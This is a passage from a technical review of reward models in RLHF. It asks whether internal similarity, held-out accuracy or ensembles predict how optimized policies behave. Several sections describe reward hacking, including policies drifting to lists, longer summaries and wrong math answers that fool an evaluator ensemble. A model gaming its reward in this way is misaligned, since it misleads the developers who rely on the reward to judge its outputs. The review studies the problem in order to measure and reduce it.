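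The proof constructs a counterexample with two networks. In the first, every label has a vector of the same length pointing in its own direction, and the hidden states for each label's inputs cluster around that vector. In the second, the vectors are permuted among the labels, and each cluster moves with its label. For example, "truck" might be between "automobile" and "ship" in the first network but between "automobile" and "horse" in the second. Every input is still closest to the right label, but no linear map undoes the rearrangement. Lengthening all the label vectors then makes both networks assign nearly all the probability to the same answers, so their probabilities converge, while their hidden states don't change.

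In a simulation of this construction, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the networks' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation of their hidden states stayed at or below 0.001.

Something similar happens in training. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional hidden states, trained separately on the same photographs, placed trucks differently in the way just described. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so this example shows that equally good networks can differ inside, not that networks with nearly equal outputs can. Wider networks may be less prone to this. On an artificial task, networks with wider layers, trained from different random starts, were more alike in both their outputs and hidden states than narrower ones.

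Networks with close outputs do have similar hidden states if closeness is measured with a stricter distance than KL divergence. KL divergence gives little weight to labels that both networks assign very low probability, even if one assigns one in a thousand and the other one in a billion. Nielsen and colleagues therefore compare log-probabilities. Roughly, they scale each network's log-probabilities by their typical spread, subtract one network's from the other's, and take the largest standard deviation of the difference across inputs or labels. If this distance is ε and the hidden states have M entries, the dissimilarity of the hidden states is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 is very dissimilar. In the simulation, the distance stayed near 1.32 while the KL divergence approached zero. The limit is loose, and for hidden states with 4,096 entries it is informative only if ε is below 0.00012.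 *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related limit and extends it to KL divergence, provided no probability gets too close to zero, a condition that the permutation construction violates.

### Why a scalar head allows even more

The theorem that equal outputs imply linearly related hidden states applies only when a model has more labels than its hidden state has entries. GPT-2 meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens and a few thousand entries at most. A reward model doesn't, because its head is a single direction and a comparison of two responses has just two outcomes. Two reward models can therefore give exactly the same scores for every possible input with no linear map between their hidden states. If two such models do have similar hidden states, the reason may be a shared pretrained network rather than their shared scores. The theory also covers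 only the last layer.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyzes networks with a scalar head, which must give two responses the same score if their hidden states are identical. The paper splits a reward model's excess loss, compared with a predictor that uses the true preference frequencies, into embedding loss and agreement cost. Embedding loss arises when the hidden states merge responses that people treat differently. Agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can fit, such as a cycle in which people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A. Finer hidden states reduce embedding loss but can increase agreement cost by exposing more cycles.

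Their example has three responses in such a cycle, each beating the next two thirds of the time. A coarse model merges the first response with the third, and a fine one keeps all three apart. By symmetry, each model minimizes its loss by giving all three responses the same score. The two models therefore have equal scores and losses, although the coarse model's loss is entirely embedding loss and the fine model's is entirely agreement cost. If later data broke the cycle, a new head could give the first and third responses different scores in the fine model but not in the coarse one.

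### Two toy cases

Two more small models show how badly CKA, the similarity measure from the previous section, can mislead in either direction.

In the first case, both models have the hidden state (q, l), where q is the quality of a response and l its length. Model A's head uses only q and model B's only l. In the test data q and l are equal, so the better response is always the longer one, and the two models score and rank the responses identically. Their hidden states are identical too, so CKA is 1. Unlike in the example with topics, CKA stays at 1 for any inputs, because the models differ only in their heads. Swapping the heads also changes nothing on the test data. But a policy that can make a response longer without making it better will increase B's score and leave A's unchanged. This is underspecification, where the data don't determine which of several differently behaving models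 training will produce.

In the second case, model A has the hidden state (q, 10n) and model B has (q, 10m). Here q, n and m are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and both heads use only q. The rewards are the same for every response that anyone could write. For linear CKA, the squared covariance between the models is 1 per input (from q), and each model's own covariance matrix has diagonal entries 1 and 100, with a Frobenius norm of √(1² + 100²). So

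CKA = 1 / (1² + 100²) = 1/10001

which is about as low as CKA gets. The squared Procrustes distance is 1.98 out of a possible 2. Nonetheless, the two models are interchangeable for training a policy.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's hidden state and score | (q, l), score q | (q, 10n), score q |
| Model B's hidden state and score | (q, l), score l | (q, 10m), score q |
| Agreement on the test data | 100% | 100% |
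| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Optimized policies | different | identical |

Real reward models are unlikely to be this extreme. But milder versions of both cases are quite plausible, because every reward model has many directions in its last hidden state that its head ignores, and length tends to accompany quality in preference data. The second case also limits a suggestion by Gleave and colleagues that when several reward models are close in EPIC distance, applying interpretability methods to one might give some guarantees about the others. Such guarantees can apply to the models' scores, within the coverage of the test, but not to how the models compute them.

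### What the optimized policy depends on

The toy cases suggest that a policy is affected by scores alone, and for the KL-penalized objective one can prove it. For a single prompt, the policy π should maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀ is the initial policy and λ the weight on the penalty. Define a candidate solution

π_r(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

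Taking logs gives r(y) = λ log(π_r(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π_r)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π_r and positive otherwise, so π_r is the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues use this formula to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

Now train two policies from the same starting point with the same λ, one against reward model A and one against B. Dividing one formula by the other cancels π₀:

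log(π_A(y|x) / π_B(y|x)) = (r_A(x, y) − r_B(x, y)) / λ − c(x)

where c(x) = log Z_A(x) − log Z_B(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. Apart from this constant, the log-ratio of the two policies is the difference in scores divided by λ. If λ is 0.1 and A scores one response 0.5 higher than B does, while they agree about another, then policy A's odds of writing the first rather than the second are e⁵, or 148, times policy B's.

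In the first toy case, q and l are each 0 or 1. If λ = 0.5 and the initial policy writes good and bad, long and short responses equally often, the formula predicts that policy A will write good responses 88% of the time and long ones 50% of the time, while policy B will write good responses 50% of the time and long ones 88%. In the second toy case, the log-ratio is zero everywhere. The formula also accounts for the three-response example of Goodhart's law, where lowering λ first raises the true reward from 0.53 to about 0.67 and then reduces it toward 0.6.

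The size of a score gap now matters too, even where it barely affected the training loss. At λ = 1, a gap of 5 multiplies the initial odds between two responses by 148, and a gap of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000.

Hidden states don't appear in these equations. If the scores of all possible responses are known, internal similarity doesn't help predict the two policies. Researchers can even estimate how far apart the policies will be by training only one and scoring its responses with both reward models. When the score differences are small compared with λ, the KL divergence between the policies is roughly the variance of the score difference within a prompt, divided by 2λ². This estimate can miss responses that policy A rarely produces but policy B would produce often because B scores them very highly. Internal similarity is therefore useful only as evidence about untested scores. For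 example, if B's hidden states show that its score depends on length, researchers can anticipate that a policy might exploit this before they see one do so.

The derivation assumes that both policies start from the same π₀ and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training runs stop earlier, and their speed depends partly on the variance of the reward. These conditions affect how closely real policies match the formula, but hidden states still have no separate influence, because the training algorithm receives only the scores.

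### Which features a reward model learns

To predict a reward model's untested scores from its internals, it helps to know which features training produces and how flaws in those features affect a policy. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyze both questions in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, using a setting simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers. The setting is called a single-index model because the true reward depends only on the input's position along one direction. The reward follows a curve with a maximum along that direction, and a two-layer network has to learn the direction and then the curve.

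Training gives each example a weight that grows exponentially with its reward divided by a temperature. The formula for the optimal policy contains the same exponential, with λ in place of the temperature, so the weighting emphasizes the inputs that an optimized policy would favor. In the first stage of training, the network learns its features. If the temperature is above a fixed threshold that doesn't grow with d, a constant fraction of the neurons align with the true direction. At a lower temperature, the network may concentrate on a few misleading examples with high rewards before it finds the right feature. In the second stage, the features stay fixed and only the output layer trains, usually at a lower temperature that matches the policy's.

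Errors in the learned reward matter because they can make the resulting policy lose true reward. Higuchi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss from these errors. The limit grows as the policy's temperature falls, because the exponential magnifies errors where rewards are high. If the true reward has a simple rounded peak, halving the temperature multiplies the part of the limit due to imperfect features by about 3.4, other things being equal. The factor can be much larger if the weights come from an imperfect proxy reward instead of the true labels, as they would in practice. It then grows with the number of dimensions that the network's features span, and with ten dimensions it can be as high as 64.

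This suggests how an internal difference could give early warning. Two networks could both learn the true direction and predict rewards equally well on ordinary inputs, while their remaining neurons point in different directions. Errors from those neurons would start small and grow differently in each network as optimization became stronger. Higuchi and colleagues don't compare pairs of networks, so this is an extrapolation from their result. Their networks also learn from numerical rewards instead of preferences, and an upper limit on the loss doesn't show that losses of that size occur.

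## Do reward models trained on the same preferences diverge under optimization?

Reward models trained on the same preferences diverge under optimization, and they diverge more when they come from different pretrained networks. The main evidence is the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues that supplied the 25 summary-scoring models in the first section. They did not measure internal similarity, but they controlled which pretrained network each model's hidden states came from. No other published experiment on reward models seems to come closer to deliberately varying internal similarity.

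### Five pretrainings, five fine-tunings

Researchers who train several reward models usually start them all from one downloaded language model, so they can't tell what the pretraining contributed. Eisenstein and colleagues instead pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five copies of each size had the same architecture and drew on the same collection of text, but each had a different random seed, which set its initial weights and determined which part of the collection it saw. For each of three tasks, the team then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per size.

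Two of the tasks used human preference pairs, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for the replies of a helpful assistant. In the third, the policy summarized news articles and the reward model predicted whether the article supported the summary. The third task is less relevant here because its reward models learned from labels on single examples instead of preference pairs.

The 25 models in each group had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. On the assistant task, accuracy averaged 66.7%, 68.5% and 69.2% for the smallest, middle and largest model sizes, with standard deviations between 0.4 and 0.7 points. The largest standard deviation for any task and size was 1.2 points.

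The reward models then chose among n responses from the same initial policy. The table gives the share of prompts on which two reward models chose the same response. Chance agreement is 50% for two responses and 6% for sixteen.

| Task and model size | Best of 2, same pretraining | Best of 2, different pretraining | Best of 16, same pretraining | Best of 16, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
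| Summaries, 220M | 90% | 81% | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770M | 89% | 78% | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3B | 86% | 78% | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant, 220M | 89% | 81% | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant, 770M | 87% | 81% | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant, 3B | 86% | 81% | 55% | 44% |

When choosing the best of sixteen responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half of the time, on both tasks and at every model size. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, but at 3 billion parameters they still disagreed 43% of the time on summaries and 45% of the time on assistant replies.

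The table shows that as the models got larger, agreement between reward models with the same pretraining seed fell, while agreement between those with different pretraining seeds hardly changed. The gap shrank from 25 points to 17 on summaries and from 21 to 11 on assistant replies. If this trend continued at larger sizes, the fine-tuning seed would eventually matter about as much as the pretraining seed, but three sizes are too few to tell whether it would.

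Choosing different winners would do little harm if the models scored both candidates about equally. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by scoring each model's winners with the other models. For the 770-million-parameter models, choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the average score from 0.79 to 2.91 on the model used to choose them. The winners averaged 2.74 on other models with the same pretraining and 2.35 on models with different pretraining. The gain was therefore 92% as large on models that shared the first model's pretraining, and 74% as large on those that didn't. A developer who checks a reward model against another from the same base will miss much of the problem. The researchers suggest that Bai and colleagues (2022), who used one reward model to check another, may have understated reward hacking for this reason.

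These shares barely depend on n. With two summaries to choose from, they are 93% and 76%. This is roughly what we would expect if two models' scores for the same prompt were jointly normal with equal variance, because the confirmed share of the gain would then equal the correlation between the scores for any n. A correlation of 0.76 also implies that the models order 77% of pairs the same way, and the measured figure was 78%. So the divergence under best-of-n could have been predicted from how the two reward models scored ordinary samples from the policy, without examining hidden states.

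### What reinforcement learning adds

Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings fell during training, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. It was also substantially lower between reward models from different pretraining runs. They interpret this as underspecification, meaning that the preference data did not determine how the models would score responses unlike those in the data.

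Part of the fall might occur because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, and five summaries of similar quality are harder to rank consistently than five of varied quality. The lower correlation between reward models from different pretrainings is harder to explain this way, because both kinds of pair ranked the same summaries.

Experiments with ensembles show that the disagreement affected the quality of the policy. Each ensemble combined the scores of five reward models into one, for example by taking the mean. The five models either came from different pretraining runs or shared one and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The table shows reinforcement learning results on the assistant task with the smallest reward models. The gold reward is the score from a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences.

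| Weight on the KL penalty (λ) | Single reward model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The choice of reward made almost no difference to the policy when the penalty was strong, so a test under light optimization would have missed the differences that appeared when it was weak. With a weak penalty, the single reward model and the ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining both produced bad policies, while the ensemble whose members were pretrained separately lost only part of its gain.

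Larger reward models had less of a problem. With 3 billion parameters and λ = 0.01, the gold reward on the assistant task was 2.25 for single models, 2.56 for the ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 2.65 for the ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. On summaries at this size, averaging the members' scores gave the two ensembles nearly equal gold rewards (2.36 and 2.37, against 1.73 for single models). Taking the median gave the separately pretrained ensemble a higher gold reward than the other, 2.43 to 2.21.

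Best-of-n gave smaller differences. The measure was how often the chosen response beat one from the initial policy, according to the larger T5 model:

| 3B reward models, mean score | Single | Same pretraining | Different pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2 also rated single reward models significantly worse than ensembles. The two kinds of ensemble differed significantly in its ratings of summaries, but not in its ratings of assistant replies. Its ratings showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's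 did.

A standard formula explains why the origin of the members matters. If each of n members makes errors with variance v, and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each member's error has variance v, the average of five members with independent errors has an error variance of 0.2v. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the variance is 0.6v, and adding members can't bring it below 0.5v. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows a related result for optimized policies: if the n members are unbiased and drawn independently, the expected gold reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n. According to the paper, members tuned from one base model may have correlated errors, which limits how much gold reward an ensemble can recover. In 2022, before anyone had varied the pretraining, Gleave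 and Irving attributed their disappointing ensemble results to a common base model.

### Errors that all the models shared

Even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models didn't stop reward hacking. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists, and the same happened with three of the five members when each was used alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. People had slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, and optimization amplified both preferences far beyond anything in the preference data. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims is rarely wrong. Ensembles helped only a little on the news task, and it hardly mattered whether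 their members shared the same pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles extrapolate. Members tend to disagree about borderline cases, which is useful, but they may all err in the same direction on responses unlike their training data. The policy can then shift toward responses that all the members overrate.

Reward models with different origins can therefore still fail together, because the preference data are a common source of error. Comparing the models' outputs or internals does not reliably reveal such errors. The lists suggest that individual reward models can still lead to different policies, since half of all replies became lists when policies were optimized against three of the five members, but apparently not with the other two.

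Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how similar the hidden states were in this experiment. Different seeds don't guarantee low similarity. Kornblith and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random starts, and the networks were alike enough for CKA to match their layers almost perfectly. The T5 reward models might therefore have had high CKA across pretrainings, in which case the divergence would have come from differences that CKA barely registers. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 pretrained networks, so other researchers could rebuild the reward models and measure their CKA.

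### Ten heads on one network

The opposite design keeps the hidden states identical and varies only the reward head. For *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained a single reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs, starting from Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model. They then froze everything below the head, added nine more heads and trained all ten on the same data. Each head is a list of 2,048 weights, and the ten resulting reward models differ only in those weights. Their last hidden states are the same for every input, so the CKA between any two of them is exactly 1.

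The ten scores for a single response still varied a lot. Their variance on a scale from 1 to 20 averaged between 4.2 and 5.6 across the four categories of RewardBench, or a standard deviation of a little over 2 points. But some of this variation may be harmless, coming from a constant that each model adds to all its scores for a prompt. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also computed the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, which removes any such constant.

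| RewardBench category | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the gap | Estimated share of the variance common to both responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 72% |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 99% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that scores for rejected responses vary as much as scores for preferred ones. If the two scores varied independently, the variance of the gap between them would then be twice that of a single score. By this estimate, 72% to 99% of the apparent disagreement was a constant that has no effect on a policy.

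Some of the remaining disagreement may be a difference of scale. If five heads put the preferred response 2 points ahead and the other five put it 4 points ahead, the gap has a variance of 1.1 even though all ten heads agree on the order. A developer can cancel such a difference by adjusting λ. The variances alone don't show how much of the disagreement is about scale and how much is about order, but counting how often two heads order a pair differently would.

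There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that this disagreement would last. With the hidden states frozen, training a linear head is logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so different heads can't get stuck in separate local minima. Ten heads trained to completion on the same data should agree on every direction that the preference pairs test. These heads trained for only 2,060 steps at a low learning rate. With this optimizer, each weight could move by a total of roughly 0.01, about the size of the random values such a layer usually starts with. Much of the variation is therefore probably left over from initialization. This would also explain why so much of it is constant within a prompt. Each training step changes the head according to the difference between two hidden states, so it does little to correct how the head scores what the two responses have in common.

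For the same reasons, the ten heads are a poor substitute for ten separately trained reward models, although *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes them as independently trained. Heads on one network can still provide useful information about errors. In *Risk-Aware Alignment*, the same three researchers also trained twenty heads together with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model beneath them. These reward models were weak, averaging 58.6% accuracy. The researchers then ran PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, against one head at a time.

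A policy with 7 billion parameters ended up worse than the initial policy, as measured by the gold reward, in 28% of cases when it could move only a little and in 64% when it could move furthest. The researchers then centered each score and divided it by the variance among the other nineteen heads, which gave disputed scores less weight. The failure rate dropped to between 5% and 7%. The twenty heads had identical hidden states, so no measure of internal similarity at the last layer could have distinguished them, but their disagreement helped identify unreliable scores.

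### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

The T5 copies differed only by a random seed. Public reward models start from language models that different companies pretrained on different text, and they differ systematically. In 2025, Christian and colleagues examined ten high-ranking reward models from RewardBench, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. One developer had trained two of them, one Gemma-based and one Llama-based, on the same preference data. When the two models scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and the Llama-based model to "freedom". Their lowest-scoring answers differed even more. The Gemma-based model's were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

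The average Kendall's tau of 0.55 between the ten models comes from a larger test, in which each model ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors choose between two at a time. The average tau between the models and the visitors was only 0.29, so the models agreed more with each other than with these human raters, who are not a representative sample. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it about 320th on average. As with the T5 ensembles, much of the models' agreement may have been shared error.

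Across ten public models, the base model on its own accounted for 27% of the variance in how similarly pairs of models ranked tokens. But when Christian and colleagues added each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard to the regression, leaderboard position absorbed most of the effect (a coefficient of 0.69, against 0.05 for the base model). The two factors are hard to separate because the three largest Gemma-based models were also the three best-ranked. The models also differ in size, training data and developer, so comparing these ten can't establish how much of the variation is due to the base model.

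In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) therefore trained new reward models. They first made the contrast between "love" and "freedom" more precise, using a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency (achievement, ability, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). Over 54 variants of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The underlying language models' probabilities for these words showed the same leanings before any reward training.

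The controlled experiment used reward models trained from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference data and settings. One pair was trained on 77,000 preferences, with scores recorded every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four recordings and then persisted. Other pairs were trained on 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from another dataset. With about 100,000 preferences, the gap between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned toward communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap to the other two remained after 100,000 preferences.

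This is good evidence that a base model can influence what a reward model prefers even when the preference data are the same. It is weaker evidence about how well that influence persists through training, because the training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Full training might have erased more of the influence. Each combination of base model and data apparently had only one seed, so it's hard to compare the gaps with ordinary variation between runs. The responses were single words, and nobody trained a policy on these reward models.

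Only a side observation bears on the hidden states. Christian and colleagues tested two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, whose developers had added a term to the training objective that preserves the hidden states' ability to generate text. After training on more than 630,000 preferences, these two still had a striking gap. One would expect this if the leanings are in the inherited hidden states and ordinary reward training gradually overwrites them. But the two models also differed from the others in their data and other training details, and Christian and colleagues call for more targeted experiments.

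An inherited leaning could affect a policy twice, because the optimal policy depends on both the initial policy and the reward model. If a developer builds both on Llama, a preference for "freedom" enters through each. A strong KL penalty limits the reward model's influence, but by keeping the policy closer to the initial policy, which has the same leaning.

### Larger models and different families

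No one appears to have repeated the five-by-five design with reward models above 3 billion parameters, probably because it requires pretraining each network five times. The evidence from larger models is indirect. In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that instruction-tuned Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion gave to "freedom" and "love". In all 21 combinations, Llama leaned more toward "freedom" and Gemma more toward "love", and the gap generally grew with size. So scale alone doesn't seem to make language models converge on the same leanings. The comparison doesn't show whether reward training removes more of the difference in large models.

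Combining models from different families should give more varied errors than combining seeds, but it doesn't guarantee that the errors are different enough to prevent exploitation. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school math problems, using as the reward the average log-probability of "Yes" when four evaluators judged a solution. The evaluators were the model itself (a Qwen model), a Llama model, a Mistral model and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average reward kept rising, so the policy had found incorrect answers that satisfied the evaluators as a group. The evaluators were prompted language models with no reward training, and one of them was the model being trained, which makes the setup easier to exploit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from the wider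 literature that using different seeds or models doesn't ensure different errors on the outputs that optimization reaches.

Policies can also diverge under the same reward if their pretraining differs. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took two versions of a language model that differed in the last portion of their pretraining data and trained both to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a reward based only on whether the answer was correct. Both learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7%. But one version's rate of refusing requests fell by 16.9 points and the other's by 6.1, although the reward had nothing to do with refusals. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every policy for a task from the same network.

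Training runs that start from the same network and use the same reward still produce slightly different policies. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* trained eighty copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with ordinary PPO on the average score of ten Gemma heads, and the policies' measured gold rewards still varied. Some of the divergence between policies trained on two different reward models will therefore come from this variation between runs.

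## How well does held-out accuracy predict the optimized policy?

Held-out accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well and those of reinforcement learning less well. In the most systematic test so far, its correlation with the outcome was about 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning. Internal similarity could help only by predicting the part of the outcome that accuracy and other simple measures of the scores leave unexplained. The experiments in this section show how large that part is, but none of them compared hidden states, so they don't show whether internal similarity would predict it.

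### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the gold reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. The gold reward was the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human judgments. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized policies against them.

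Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the gold reward to zero at the start. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

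Suppose one proxy has α = 1 and β = 0.25 under best-of-n (these numbers are invented). The gold reward is 0.90 at n = 16, peaks at 1 when n is about 147, and falls back to 0.90 at n = 3,000. A second proxy with the same α but half the β reaches 1.13 at n = 16 and 1.77 at n = 3,000. Its lead over the first grows from 26% to almost 100%, so a comparison at small n would miss most of the difference.

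In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, and only β varied. By this formula, all the proxies give the same gold reward at d = 1, and their gold rewards diverge as optimization continues. In the T5 ensemble experiments in the previous section, the choice of reward similarly mattered little until the KL penalty was weak. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

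The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

They also asked whether two reward models with equal held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. They describe their results at n = 1,000 as weak evidence that such models do. If this were true in general, internal similarity would add little to a prediction based on held-out loss. But the proxies all had the same architecture and learned from one gold model. Most of the plotted results were also averages over several seeds, which hides differences between individual models.

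### How the peak depends on the amount of data

The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

This result comes from a simple selection problem, in which every possible response has a normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. Separately, a policy within a KL divergence of K from a starting policy that ignores reward can't gain more than σ√(2K). The lower of these two limits applies.

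A gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward under best-of-n, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. For the larger proxies, though, √log M fit better than log M. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

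More data therefore raises the peak slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √log M by only 40%. Under the same rule, the KL budget for optimization should grow like log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL, or roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-n.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, but didn't train policies. Their law describes how a training recipe improves with data, so it can't distinguish two reward models trained on the same number of comparisons.

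### Ninety pairs of reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined such differences between individual models. They fine-tuned ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. Accuracy here means how often the proxy orders test pairs the way the gold model does, which is the same as behavioral agreement between the two reward models.

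For each combination, the researchers optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, with identical settings, and computed

(gold reward of the proxy's policy − initial gold reward) / (gold reward of the gold model's policy − initial gold reward)

A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and a negative value means it made the policy worse. The table shows how well accuracy predicted this ratio.

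| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row measures how well a developer would do by choosing the most accurate reward model. It is the average of 1/rank for the policy optimized against that model, with the nine policies ranked by outcome. The score would be 1 if that policy always ranked first, 0.5 if it always ranked second, and 0.31 on average if the reward model were chosen at random. Choosing the most accurate reward model is clearly better than choosing at random, but with PPO it often doesn't produce the best policy.

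The 90 combinations come from only ten models, so they are not independent. The ten models also share a pretrained network and differ mainly in how many wrong labels they were trained on. Their accuracies therefore vary widely, which tends to raise the correlation. Accuracy would be a weaker predictor among models whose accuracies were nearly equal.

### Why equal accuracy gave unequal outcomes

There is a simple theory under which accuracy would determine everything. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the share of any gain in proxy reward that is also a gain in gold reward depends only on accuracy a. Wen and colleagues computed this relationship numerically, but it has a short formula:

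share = sin²(π(a − ½))

An accuracy of 70% gives 35%, 80% gives 65% and 90% gives 90%. In this theory, the gold reward can never fall as the proxy reward rises. But it fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so real errors are not just noise of this kind. Wen and colleagues also found outliers. With one gold reward model, best-of-n with large n hardly reduced the gold reward under any proxy. With another, the gold reward fell under nearly all of them, even where the proxies had similar accuracy.

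Accuracy also doesn't reflect where in the ranking the errors fall. For example, suppose two proxies each rank the same 16 responses to one prompt. The first puts the best eight in random order and ranks everything else correctly, while the second does the same with the worst eight. Both order about 88% of pairs correctly. In best-of-16, however, the second proxy always selects the best response, while the first is equally likely to select any of the top eight. If the gold rewards are normally distributed, the first proxy's average gain is only 43% of the second's.

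Wen and colleagues built test sets from different parts of the gold ranking to see which errors matter. Accuracy on pairs of middling and poor responses best predicted best-of-n outcomes, while accuracy on pairs of good and middling responses worked better for PPO. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, toward responses that the gold model ranks highly, so mistakes among good responses hurt the result more.

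Testing on responses from the model being optimized did not reliably help accuracy predict the optimized policy. The Spearman correlation was higher than with the original RewardBench responses for PPO (0.65 versus 0.61) but lower for best-of-n (0.64 versus 0.75). These responses came from the model before optimization, so they may have been unlike the ones PPO later produced.

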